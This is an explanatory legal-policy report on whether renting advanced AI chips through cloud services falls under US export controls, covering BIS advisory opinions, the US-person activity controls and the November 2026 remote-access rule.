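# Bringing rented cloud computing under US export controls: options and legal obstacles

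## How US export controls work and where rented computing power falls outside them

US export controls require companies to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software and technical know-how abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian products and "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to limit China's access to the most powerful AI processors.

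The EAR mainly control items, a term that covers commodities, software and technology but not services. Renting out computing power is a service, so a company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could often legally rent time on one in someone else's data center.

### What a cloud customer rents

Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS) providers rent out processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure are well-known examples. A provider may own the data center or lease space in one. A customer that wants to train an AI model can rent several thousand chips for a few weeks, upload its code and data, run the job and download the result. It does all this by remote access, meaning over a network from a different location than the chips. During the rental, the customer gets most of the benefits of owning the hardware.

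Software as a service gives the customer much less control, because the vendor runs its own application, such as web email or an accounting package, and decides what the machines compute. Access to a finished AI model is similar. The customer sends in a question or a document and gets an answer back, while the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) stay with the vendor. The customer can use the model but cannot use the vendor's chips to build a rival from scratch. This distinction is less clear when a vendor lets customers retrain its model on their own data. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is still the closest substitute for having the chip, so the policy debate centers on it.

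### From item to license

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes everything physically in the United States, with some exclusions such as published software. It also includes all US-origin items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made items. If neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under them.

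The next step is to classify the item. The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a five-character code. AI chips above a certain performance fall under 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The first digit marks the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter marks the type of item (A for physical equipment, D for software, E for technology). In this report, "advanced chips" means the processors and computers under these two codes and a few related ones. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall under EAR99 and usually need no license.

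The exporter then checks the destination. For most listed items, the exporter uses a chart of countries against reasons for control, where an X means a license is required. For advanced chips, BIS instead uses lettered groups of countries. The most important is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia.

An export to a destination that raises no concern can still require a license, because BIS also controls exports by end user and end use. Its Entity List names organizations to which exporters may not send specified items without a license. End-use controls require a license depending on what the recipient will do with the item, such as building a supercomputer in China. For advanced chips, BIS considers not only the destination but also whether the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A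 Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore treated much like its parent. This report calls a company that meets this headquarters test a "restricted customer".

If the transaction needs a license, the exporter checks whether a license exception applies. If none does, the exporter requests a license from BIS, which may review the application case by case or start from a presumption of approval or denial.

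Some of these requirements apply whatever the exporter knew, but others, including most end-use controls, apply only if it had "knowledge". Since 1996, the definition of knowledge has included reason to know and awareness of a high probability (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). An exporter that ignores warning signs can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense. In July 2025, BIS reached a settlement on that basis with an exporter, which paid a $140 million penalty.

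An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. So does giving a foreign party control of certain spacecraft, if the person who gives it is in the United States, even if the spacecraft does not move. BIS has written no equivalent rule for computers. A remote customer who runs a job on a chip in Virginia does not move the chip and ordinarily learns nothing about how to make one.

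An in-country transfer is harder to rule out. If a data center in Malaysia starts to serve a Chinese customer, one could argue that its chips have a new end user even though they have not moved. How far that argument extends is now in legal dispute.

### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

Many advanced AI chips are designed in the United States and manufactured in Taiwan. The EAR can apply to these chips even if they go from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States.

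US content can bring a foreign-made product under the EAR. The product is generally covered if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations under heavier restrictions. For some products, any US content is enough.

The more important route for chips is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad with US technology. BIS has more than a dozen versions, each with its own scope. Under the version for advanced computing, a chip must meet two conditions. It must be on the control list under 3A090 or a related entry, and it must either be the direct product of specified US technology or software or come from a plant where equipment essential to production is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts as essential. Leading chip factories depend heavily on American tools and design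 software, so this version covers nearly every chip relevant to this report. It applies to every destination worldwide.

Once a chip is under US jurisdiction, whether a particular shipment or transfer needs a license depends on the destination, end user and end use. The holder of a Taiwanese-made chip in Malaysia, for example, must check all three before shipping or transferring it.

### Measuring a chip

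BIS needs a number that separates AI processors from ordinary electronics, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists largely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated across them.

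The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but BIS does not count that. The chip's TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. The result is practically the same with 8-bit numbers, because they are half as long and the chip processes them twice as fast.

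A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the top tier of 3A090, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. This second test stops buyers from getting around the TPP threshold with a larger number of small, efficient chips. The H100, at 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19.

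### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications, required a license to send chips and computers in those categories to China, and added controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The original test combined a chip's processing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for the Chinese market that were nearly as powerful but had slower connections. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with measures of TPP and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to the rest of D:5 and to many countries in groups D:1 and D:4. It applied a presumption of approval to applications for most of the added countries, but a presumption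 of denial to those for Macau, D:5 countries and restricted customers elsewhere, which closed off the workaround of buying through a foreign subsidiary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since loosened the policy by allowing case-by-case review of applications to send certain chips to China and Macau. Exporters still need a license to send them.

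### The chip and the hour

The controls on items, end users and end uses did not let BIS restrict a provider's sale of computing time. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explained in 2023 that the October 2022 controls covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, and that BIS regarded providing cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. BIS also treated the customer, not the provider, as the exporter of whatever the customer sent through the cloud.

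The rules therefore treated buying chips very differently from renting them. Suppose a company in Shanghai wanted to train a model on a thousand H100s. The seller needed a license to ship them to Shanghai, which BIS would presumptively refuse. But the company could use a thousand identical chips in a foreign data center with just an account and a means of payment. CSET pointed out that a Chinese cloud company could even buy the chips for its own data center in Virginia, because the sale involved no export.

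The gap covered only chips that had reached the data center lawfully. A provision known as General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from using, storing, financing or servicing an item they know was exported in violation of the EAR, so a provider could not legally rent out chips it knew were smuggled. BIS could also restrict what US persons do or support, even when no controlled item moves. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organized under US law, and anyone located in the United States. CSET considered this power the only available way to control cloud services under the EAR as then written, but an awkward one, since providers had no duty to find out where their customers were.

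BIS also began to put pressure on companies that sell chips to cloud providers. According to Morgan Lewis, its May 2025 guidance told sellers to treat it as a warning sign if an IaaS provider could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. The guidance made a provider's customers relevant to the sale of chips to that provider, but renting out the computing power remained outside the EAR.

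As of December 2026, rented computing power is still not an item under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). But since November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they are for a data center that gives restricted customers a significant volume of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a significant volume is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s.

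### Four cases

How far any control reaches depends on where the chips are, who runs them and how much the provider knows. The four cases below show the effect of each factor separately. In all four, the company behind the rental is headquartered in China.

In **Case A**, the company rents advanced chips in a US provider's data center in Virginia. The chips are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States. But they have not left the country, so there is no shipment abroad to license. The provider is a US person.

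In **Case B**, the customer rents from a US provider's data center in Malaysia. The chips left the US, or moved between two foreign countries, before the customer logged in, and BIS can attach conditions to that movement. If the provider operates through a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, CSET notes that the subsidiary is not a US person under the EAR, although its American employees are.

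In **Case C**, the customer rents computing power in Malaysia from a Singapore-owned provider. No US persons are involved, so a rule about their conduct would not apply. Only the hardware comes under US jurisdiction, through the foreign direct product rule, even if it was shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

**Case D.** The company's foreign subsidiaries rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers. Each subsidiary is a restricted customer because of its parent, but a provider has to find out who the parent is, and no provider can see how much the group rents in total. Chips spread across providers are much worse than one large cluster for training a big model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. They are much better suited to work that divides into separate jobs, such as running an existing model.

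## Whether renting computing power counts as an export

The EAR require licenses for certain exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so whether they cover a rental depends on how they define those words. Most of the definitions, which are in part 734, describe an item moving or information reaching someone new. In *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, Villasenor (2016) explains that jurisdiction often depends on where something is, and privacy and security depend on who has access to it, but export control is mainly about movement. For example, if controlled data are found on a server in Europe, whether anyone broke US export law often depends on whether the data came from the United States.

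### The definitions

Under section 734.13, emailing a controlled blueprint abroad is an export, just as mailing it is. Lawyers call the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export", because the EAR treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export. Section 734.14 defines reexports in much the same way, for shipments and releases abroad.

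Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such information orally or in writing. The current wording comes from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). In that final rule, BIS wrote that theoretical or potential access is not a release, and that seeing equipment does not necessarily reveal how to make it.

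The definition of an in-country transfer, in section 734.16, is different because a new end use or end user is enough, even if nothing moves and nobody learns anything. BIS added the words "end use" in 2016. Four commenters objected that this expanded the controls to changes that exporters could not know about or prevent. BIS replied that a license covers only the use that the applicant described, so a different use is a material change.

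Section 734.18 lists activities that are not exports, reexports or transfers. The list does not mention renting out computers. Its most relevant item for cloud computing is sending or storing unclassified technology or software with end-to-end encryption. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective, nobody may intentionally store the data in a D:5 country, and no third party may have the means to decrypt the data. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a company that backs up its emails to a foreign server. The company may not need a license, or even have to check whether the emails contain controlled technology, until it gives a foreign person the means to read them. This exemption is more useful for storage than for computing, since chips normally work on decrypted data.

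### The 2009 opinion on computing capacity

BIS first addressed cloud computing on January 13, 2009, in an advisory opinion, a letter that answers a company's questions about how the regulations apply to its situation (BIS, 2009). The company had asked about cloud computing and grid computing, in which customers run applications on a loose group of scattered machines. It told BIS that customers used the capacity to store data or run "pre-determined programs" on their own data. The provider could not see which application a customer was running, and any software customers had to download was generally open source.

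BIS concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR if the provider transferred no controlled software or technology, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. It accepted the company's description of computing capacity as a service. It also concluded that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

BIS still applied other parts of the EAR to providers, including the restrictions on US persons, which barred them from knowingly assisting certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities.

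Another answer concerned License Exception APP, which allowed companies to export certain computers without applying for a license. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not have physical or computational access to the computers. BIS wrote that the condition still applied if a cloud provider received such a computer, even if the provider used it for a service outside the EAR. But BIS decided that the condition did not apply where a customer's work could run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which, because it considered the condition impractical in those cases. BIS had therefore already restricted remote access in 2009 by attaching a condition to the export of the machine.

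### Who exports the results

The company also asked whether a provider was the exporter of "derivative data", meaning whatever a customer's computations produced. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority of a "principal party in interest" to control the sending of items out of the country. A principal party in interest is whoever receives the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that this was the user, who benefits most from exporting its own data. However, BIS assumed that the user was abroad and concluded that it therefore "cannot be the exporter". The provider was not the exporter either, unless it was acting as the agent of a foreign party that had arranged the export.

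Lawyers often summarize this as a rule that the customer is the exporter. Nixon Peabody (2011), for example, wrote that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the user. This summary works for American customers but can fail for foreign ones. If an engineering company in Ohio uses a cloud server to produce controlled turbine designs and sends them to a foreign buyer, it is the exporter and may need a license. But if a company in Shanghai downloads the results of its own computing job from a server in Virginia, the transaction has no exporter under the 2009 reasoning, even though data have left the United States.

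In its 2016 rule, BIS took a more workable approach to the release of technology and software. Someone who uses a password to take technology out of a database causes the release, whether or not they are in the United States or know that the technology is controlled. The person who put the technology there does not cause its release, just as the exporter of a machine does not cause the buyer to reexport it later. Under this approach, the Shanghai company would be responsible if its download released controlled technology. Someone who stored the technology could still be liable for conspiring with the downloader, or for storing it knowing that a violation would follow.

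In its second advisory opinion, of January 11, 2011, BIS considered whether a provider needed deemed export licenses for foreign IT employees who could see customers' controlled data. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS answered that it did not, because the provider was not the exporter of the data. Providers therefore did not have to search customers' files for controlled technology before hiring a foreign administrator.

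Burns (2011), an export lawyer, pointed out that the problem also applies to internet traffic in general, which passes through many servers. A foreign administrator of any of these servers could see controlled technology by using a packet sniffer, a tool for reading passing data. Some of the servers may be abroad even if the sender and recipient are both in the United States. If everyone who handled data in transit counted as an exporter, ordinary internet use would require a great many licenses.

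### The 2014 opinion on software in the cloud

The third opinion extended the 2009 reasoning from computing capacity to software. A company asked whether foreign government customers could use certain encryption software through "cloud-based storefronts", where an application runs on the seller's server and customers don't download it. Sending those customers the software itself might require a license.

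BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that letting a user run a program on a remote server does not export the software, because the program stays on the server while the user sends data and receives processed data back. BIS added that there might still be an export of technology. This arrangement would now be called software as a service, and Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with allowing that industry to grow without treating every customer interaction as a potential export.

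BIS also considered servers abroad. It wrote that a company could export the encryption software to a non-government recipient in most countries to set up a storefront there, and that no reexport would take place if government customers then used the software. This is relevant to chips in a Malaysian data center, which have also left the United States before the customer uses them. But BIS did not discuss, here or in 2009, whether giving those customers access might be an in-country transfer.

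BIS made its most general statement on the subject in 2016, after two commenters asked about the status of services. It said the EAR "do not control services as such", except for the restrictions on US persons' support for weapons programs and General Prohibition 10, which covers items involved in violations. Otherwise, it said, companies did not need to analyze a service separately from the items that moved in connection with it.

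### What does count as an export in a cloud transaction

A rental can include exports even if the rental itself is not one. The 2009 letter gives two examples. A provider that sends software to a customer exports it, unless the software is publicly available and therefore outside the EAR. Unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting can also be controlled technology if they teach the customer how to use the system. *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (*National Law Review*, 2014) warned that providers could unwittingly trigger export rules in ways like these.

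License keys are another example. Since December 2024, section 734.19 has classified a software license key the same way as the software or hardware it unlocks. If sending the hardware to a customer requires an export license, so does sending the key. A later restriction on the customer, such as an Entity List designation, also applies to new keys. A company that has already bought a machine may therefore be unable to renew its right to use it.

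| What happens | Treatment under the EAR | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A customer in Shanghai runs a job on a chip in Virginia | No export of the chip | Nobody, for the chip |
| The provider sends the customer unpublished software | Export of software | Provider |
| The provider sends the customer unpublished technical instructions | Export, if the instructions are controlled technology | Provider |
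| The provider sends a software license key abroad | Same controls as for the software or hardware it unlocks | Provider |
| A US customer stores controlled technology on a foreign server | Export, unless the encryption exemption applies | Customer |
| A US customer sends controlled results to a foreign buyer | Export of technology | Customer |
| Someone shares a password, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release of technology | Needs the same authorization as transferring the technology | Person who shares the password |

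### Whether a lease is an in-country transfer

The best textual argument that the EAR already cover some rentals comes from the definition of an in-country transfer. Suppose a US provider in Malaysia reserves 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company for three years. Other customers used the chips before, but now the Chinese company alone decides what the chips are used for. In ordinary language, the chips have a new user. If they also have a new "end user" in the legal sense, the provider has transferred them to a restricted customer, and that transfer required a license even before the November 2026 rule.

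The advisory opinions do not rule this out. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 described customers who ran predetermined programs on shared machines, whereas the Chinese company in this example has machines to itself and runs whatever it likes. In its answer on License Exception APP, BIS also distinguished between systems on which each machine's user can be identified and those on which they cannot, and the user of a dedicated cluster is easy to identify. BIS then broadened the definition of an in-country transfer in 2016, after issuing all three opinions.

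However, the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A cloud customer uses the chips but does not receive them in the usual sense. The provider houses and maintains them and can switch them off. A leased machine tool, by contrast, goes to the lessee's factory. In guidance on its website, BIS has also described an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another within a foreign country. A remote lease involves no shipment of the chips, and normally no release of technology. The regulation is worded more broadly than the guidance and takes precedence over it, but the guidance makes it harder to argue that providers should have known that a lease was a transfer.

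A transfer must also take place within a single foreign country, so the argument cannot apply to chips in Virginia. If the chips are in Malaysia and the customer is in Shanghai, it works only if "within the same foreign country" refers to the location of the chips, not the new user. The argument is stronger if the customer is a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

It is also unclear how long a customer would have to use a chip to become its end user. Providers constantly reassign chips between customers. If a three-year lease is a transfer, an hour's exclusive use might be one too. Counting only long, exclusive leases as transfers would be more practical, but the definition contains no minimum period.

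BIS did not enforce the EAR as if every such lease needed a license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a license. The new rule fits this conclusion because it applies only to significant volumes of computing power. If leasing a chip to a restricted customer had already counted as transferring it to them, leasing even one would have required a license.

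The argument is more convincing if it relies on a change in end use, because then the provider can remain the end user. A data center that used its chips to serve Malaysian banks and now uses them to train a Chinese company's model is arguably using them for something different. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this approach in the November 2026 rule. If a data center starts supplying significant computing power to restricted customers after it receives its chips, the owner, operator or other "party making the transfer" must get a license. Morrison Foerster read the requirement as applying even to a holder that had no part in the original export.

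Without such a rule, it is debatable whether the end use has changed. A provider could say its end use has always been renting out computing power, and that a new customer does not change it. BIS avoided this objection by defining the restricted use as supplying computing power to particular companies above a particular threshold. That reasoning is harder to apply to rentals that predate the rule, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

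Providers that received their chips under a license have a weaker argument. In 2016, BIS described a standard license condition that prohibits in-country transfers unless the license, another authorization or the general rules allow them. If the license application described a data center for local businesses, switching to a large Chinese customer could violate the license.

### Whether the output of a computation is an item

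BIS could look at the output the customer receives instead of treating access to the chip as an export. That output can include items. For example, if a customer uses a rented cluster to produce controlled design data for a jet engine, the data are technology, and sending them out of the United States is an export no matter how the customer produced them.

The difficulty is that most output is not controlled. Information outside the EAR's definition of technology is not subject to the regulations, so a shopping recommendation or a translated document would not normally need a license.

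AI model weights are the most important case because they are what a customer takes away from a training run. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, so a foreign customer might have needed a license to download a model it had trained in a US data center. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for model weights.

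Even with such a classification, controlling output would leave a large gap. A customer could leave its model in the data center and use it from there, so only the answers crossed the border. It could also run experiments on rented chips and take home only what it learned. BIS would have to control a very wide range of information to cover everything useful a customer can do with a rented chip.

### Whether remote control amounts to possession

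For training an AI model, full control of a chip in another country is almost as useful as having one in the next room. This is an argument for treating control as equivalent to possession. The EAR already do this for certain spacecraft, which a new operator never physically receives. Launching a satellite, however, is not an export, even though the satellite leaves the United States.

The spacecraft provision shows that BIS can define exports to include transfers of control. But it also weakens the argument that transferring control of a computer already counts as an export, because BIS would not have needed to name spacecraft specifically if transferring control of any item counted.

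A cloud customer also has less control over the chips than an owner does. The provider can suspend the account, and the customer cannot resell the chips, take them apart or install them in a weapon. An exporter that ships a chip to Shanghai usually loses those safeguards. They matter less if the goal is to prevent a particular training run, because the customer may already have its model by the time the provider suspends the account.

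The provision on license keys might also cover cloud rentals, because it applies to keys that allow someone to use hardware, and a provider has to give its customer some kind of login. If the login were a license key, emailing it to Shanghai could require the same license as shipping the chip there. But the EAR have a separate term, "access information", for passwords and network access codes, and the rule on access information covers technology and software but not hardware. Treating logins as license keys would also conflict with the 2014 opinion, since customers of a cloud storefront normally have to log in too.

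### How much weight the opinions carry

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly address cloud computing, and that BIS was the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on it. Providers therefore had to rely heavily on letters BIS had written to individual companies. In the 2009 letter, BIS warned that obligations might differ if the facts deviated at all from those it had been given. Morgan Lewis (2012) likewise told clients that BIS's opinions applied only to the facts they discussed. A company renting out thousands of dedicated AI chips in 2025 was relying on guidance written for a rather different business.

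The regulations also limit the opinions' weight. Under section 734.3, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. This does not fully settle how far a provider could rely on the 2009 letter, because BIS concluded there that a service was *not* subject to the EAR. Under section 734.1, part 734 describes how far BIS has used its legal authority and does not define the limits of that authority. The 2009 opinion therefore interpreted the regulations and left open whether the underlying statute, now ECRA, would allow BIS to go further.

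BIS could withdraw the opinions by publishing a notice or new guidance, or replace them with a rule. It has used a rule this way before. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists a July 2009 interpretation with a note that a rule published that December superseded it by removing the text BIS had interpreted.

Withdrawing the letters would not by itself turn rentals into exports. The definition of an export still requires a shipment, transmission or release, except in the case of spacecraft. This requirement has changed little since BIS wrote the opinions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also defined an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" or a release. BIS's 2016 statement on services would also remain, and it carries more weight than the letters because BIS published it for everyone, in the Federal Register, to explain a final rule. To control rentals in general, BIS would have to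 defend one of the contrary readings or change the text.

The November 2026 rule kept the core of the earlier position. According to Wiley Rein, it "materially narrows" the exemption for remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

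## Controls on what US persons may support

BIS could restrict the people who sold cloud computing even while it treated the service as outside the EAR. Section 744.6 bars US persons from supporting certain weapons programs and military intelligence bodies without a license. Before November 2026, it was the only part of the EAR that directly restricted selling time on lawfully acquired chips, and it is still in force. Whether a license is required depends on who provides the service, who benefits from it and what the provider knows, not on the type of chip or its location.

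The Commerce Department introduced this kind of control in 1991 for activities connected with the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A November 1994 executive order directed the department to continue it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), the control applies to help from US persons even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. An American consultant could therefore need a license to help a foreign missile program that uses only foreign parts, and so could an American company that rents computers to the program.

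### How section 744.6 works

The current text is in *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The section applies only if a US person takes part. An American who sells cloud contracts for a French company in Paris is a US person. So is a Chinese cloud company operating in Virginia, because the definition includes anyone in the United States. A US company's foreign branch is also a US person because it belongs to the same legal entity, but a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not.

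A US person needs a license from BIS to support any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices in or by any country that is not on a list of exempt countries
- missiles in or by a country in group D:4 (missile technology concerns) or E:2 (unilateral US embargo)
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world
- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons ingredients, except in countries in the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such materials
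- military-intelligence end uses and end users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in groups E:1 (supporters of terrorism) and E:2

The control covers every stage of work on the weapons themselves, from design to repair. A US provider that knowingly rents a cluster to a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory for warhead simulations supports the design of a nuclear device, even though no chip leaves the data center.

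The military-intelligence category covers only intelligence bodies that belong to a country's armed services or national guard. CSET gives the example of the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department of the People's Liberation Army. The category excludes most of the Chinese military and China's police and civilian intelligence agencies, although other US laws may restrict dealings with them.

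Section 744.6 defines "support" in four parts. Three concern items that are not subject to the EAR: shipping them between foreign countries, transferring them within one, and facilitating either. The fourth is "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user. Selling computing time easily fits the fourth part. Under this part, BIS does not have to show that the provider exported anything or that the customer became the end user of a chip.

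The word "may" sets a low bar, because the service does not have to prove useful. A provider cannot avoid liability by ignoring warning signs, but the control applies only if it has some idea of who the customer is or what the customer is doing. For a military-intelligence end user, knowing the customer's identity is enough. A missile program that rents computers through an ordinary engineering company is harder to detect, because the provider would need to know something about the work. IaaS providers often cannot see which applications their customers run.

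A provider that has this knowledge must stop or apply for a license. BIS denies applications to support weapons activities if the support would make a material contribution to them, and no license exceptions are available for those activities. It applies a presumption of denial to applications to support military intelligence. Section 744.6 does not apply where another agency prohibits the activity or requires a license for it, as the State Department does for many defense services and the Treasury does under its sanctions.

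BIS can also notify US persons that an activity requires a license because it could involve support for a listed end use or end user. It can send the notice to one company or publish it for everyone. A notice that named a customer would settle most doubts about what a cloud provider knew, because the government would have identified the customer for it. Companies that receive no notice must still comply with the general prohibition.

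Since October 2022, BIS has used a public notice to restrict work on chip factories. US persons need a license to ship or service items that are not subject to the EAR if they know the items will help make integrated circuits at certain advanced factories in Macau or D:5 countries. For some manufacturing equipment, they need a license whatever the end use. BIS justified the notice by saying that these activities could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, and so extended a weapons control to a large commercial industry. The notice does not cover renting out computers, and whether the statute would allow a similar notice for cloud services in general is a separate question.

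### What the statute lists

BIS's power to write these controls comes from ECRA. Under 50 U.S.C. 4812, *Authority of the President*, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, whether by Americans or foreigners. The President must also control US persons' activities anywhere in the world that relate to specific missiles, nuclear explosives, biological or chemical weapons, whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services".

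Congress let the government control foreigners' dealings in items, but section 4812(a)(2) lets it control the activities of US persons only. A control on chips can therefore bind a Singaporean cloud company, while the activity controls in section 744.6 cannot.

Section 4813(d) of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Department to require licenses for US persons' activities, including "the performance of services", that may support the weapons, chemical plants and maritime nuclear projects it lists. It does not mention military, security or intelligence services. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added military intelligence to section 744.6, it relied on the list in section 4812 and a different paragraph of section 4813, according to its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021).

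At that time, the last entry on the list read "foreign military intelligence services". In December 2022, the annual defense authorization act inserted ", security, or" before "intelligence". This extended the entry to foreign militaries as a whole, security services such as national police, and intelligence services of any kind. CSET concluded that BIS now had clear authority to restrict services to all three, even if no item subject to the EAR was involved. But the amendment did not change section 744.6, so cloud providers would face no new license requirement until BIS wrote one.

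### The proposals of July 2024

On July 29, 2024, BIS proposed to use the new authority. Its main proposal would have required US persons to get a license to support the armed forces of Macau and D:5 countries, along with mercenaries, paramilitaries and others performing the same functions. They would also have needed a license to support military production, for example by helping a defense contractor build armored vehicles. BIS also proposed to drop the word "military" from its controls on support for military intelligence, which would have extended them to civilian intelligence agencies and organizations working on their behalf. The intelligence controls would have applied to 45 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China and Russia.

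In one of BIS's examples, which was close to cloud computing, US persons would need authorization to provide an intelligence end user with information technology services for ordinary business activities. Hosting a foreign intelligence agency's payroll system could therefore require a license.

BIS also proposed some exclusions from "support", including purely administrative services and, for the new military and intelligence controls, the routine business of common carriers such as shipping lines. A cloud provider could not easily use the carrier exclusion, because it concerns the movement of goods.

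BIS proposed a simpler test for organizations that assist a foreign military without belonging to it. US persons would only have to check whether a customer appeared on the Entity List with a particular footnote, rather than investigate whether it fell into this category. They would still need to watch for military production, whether or not the customer was listed.

A companion proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) covers support for foreign security services and would add item controls on facial recognition technology. The table below shows how both proposals would apply to customers in China if the US provider knows who the customer is and what the customer is doing. It leaves out any requirements under other laws.

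| Customer in China | License under section 744.6 in August 2026 | License under the 2024 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratory, for weapons work | Yes | Yes |
| Military intelligence bureau | Yes | Yes |
| Army logistics unit | No | Yes |
| Armored vehicle factory, for production work | No | Yes |
| Civilian intelligence agency | No | Yes |
| National police | No | Yes, under the companion proposal |
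| Commercial AI company with no military or intelligence work | No | No |

Comments on the proposals were due by September 27, 2024. BIS had still not adopted the main proposal in August 2026. Section 744.6 still had its military-intelligence wording then, and had last changed in January 2025. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg of a Commerce Department agenda with target dates in 2025, still described the rule on military and intelligence support as a proposed rule. The November 2026 rule then used section number 744.24, which BIS's proposal had reserved for intelligence end users. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the US-person controls among that rule's main provisions. The 2022 amendment therefore appears to have had no effect so far on what US cloud providers may sell.

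### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which explains how existing controls could apply to AI training. BIS presented the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence end uses in Macau and D:5 countries.

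The statement describes three situations that may require a license. In the first, an exporter sends advanced chips to an IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. In the second, someone transfers chips that are already at a provider, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training. BIS did not explain whether a customer who only rents the chips is a recipient. In the third, a US person supports such training or performs any service that may assist it. This situation does not require a transfer of chips, so it can apply whether or not the customer is a recipient.

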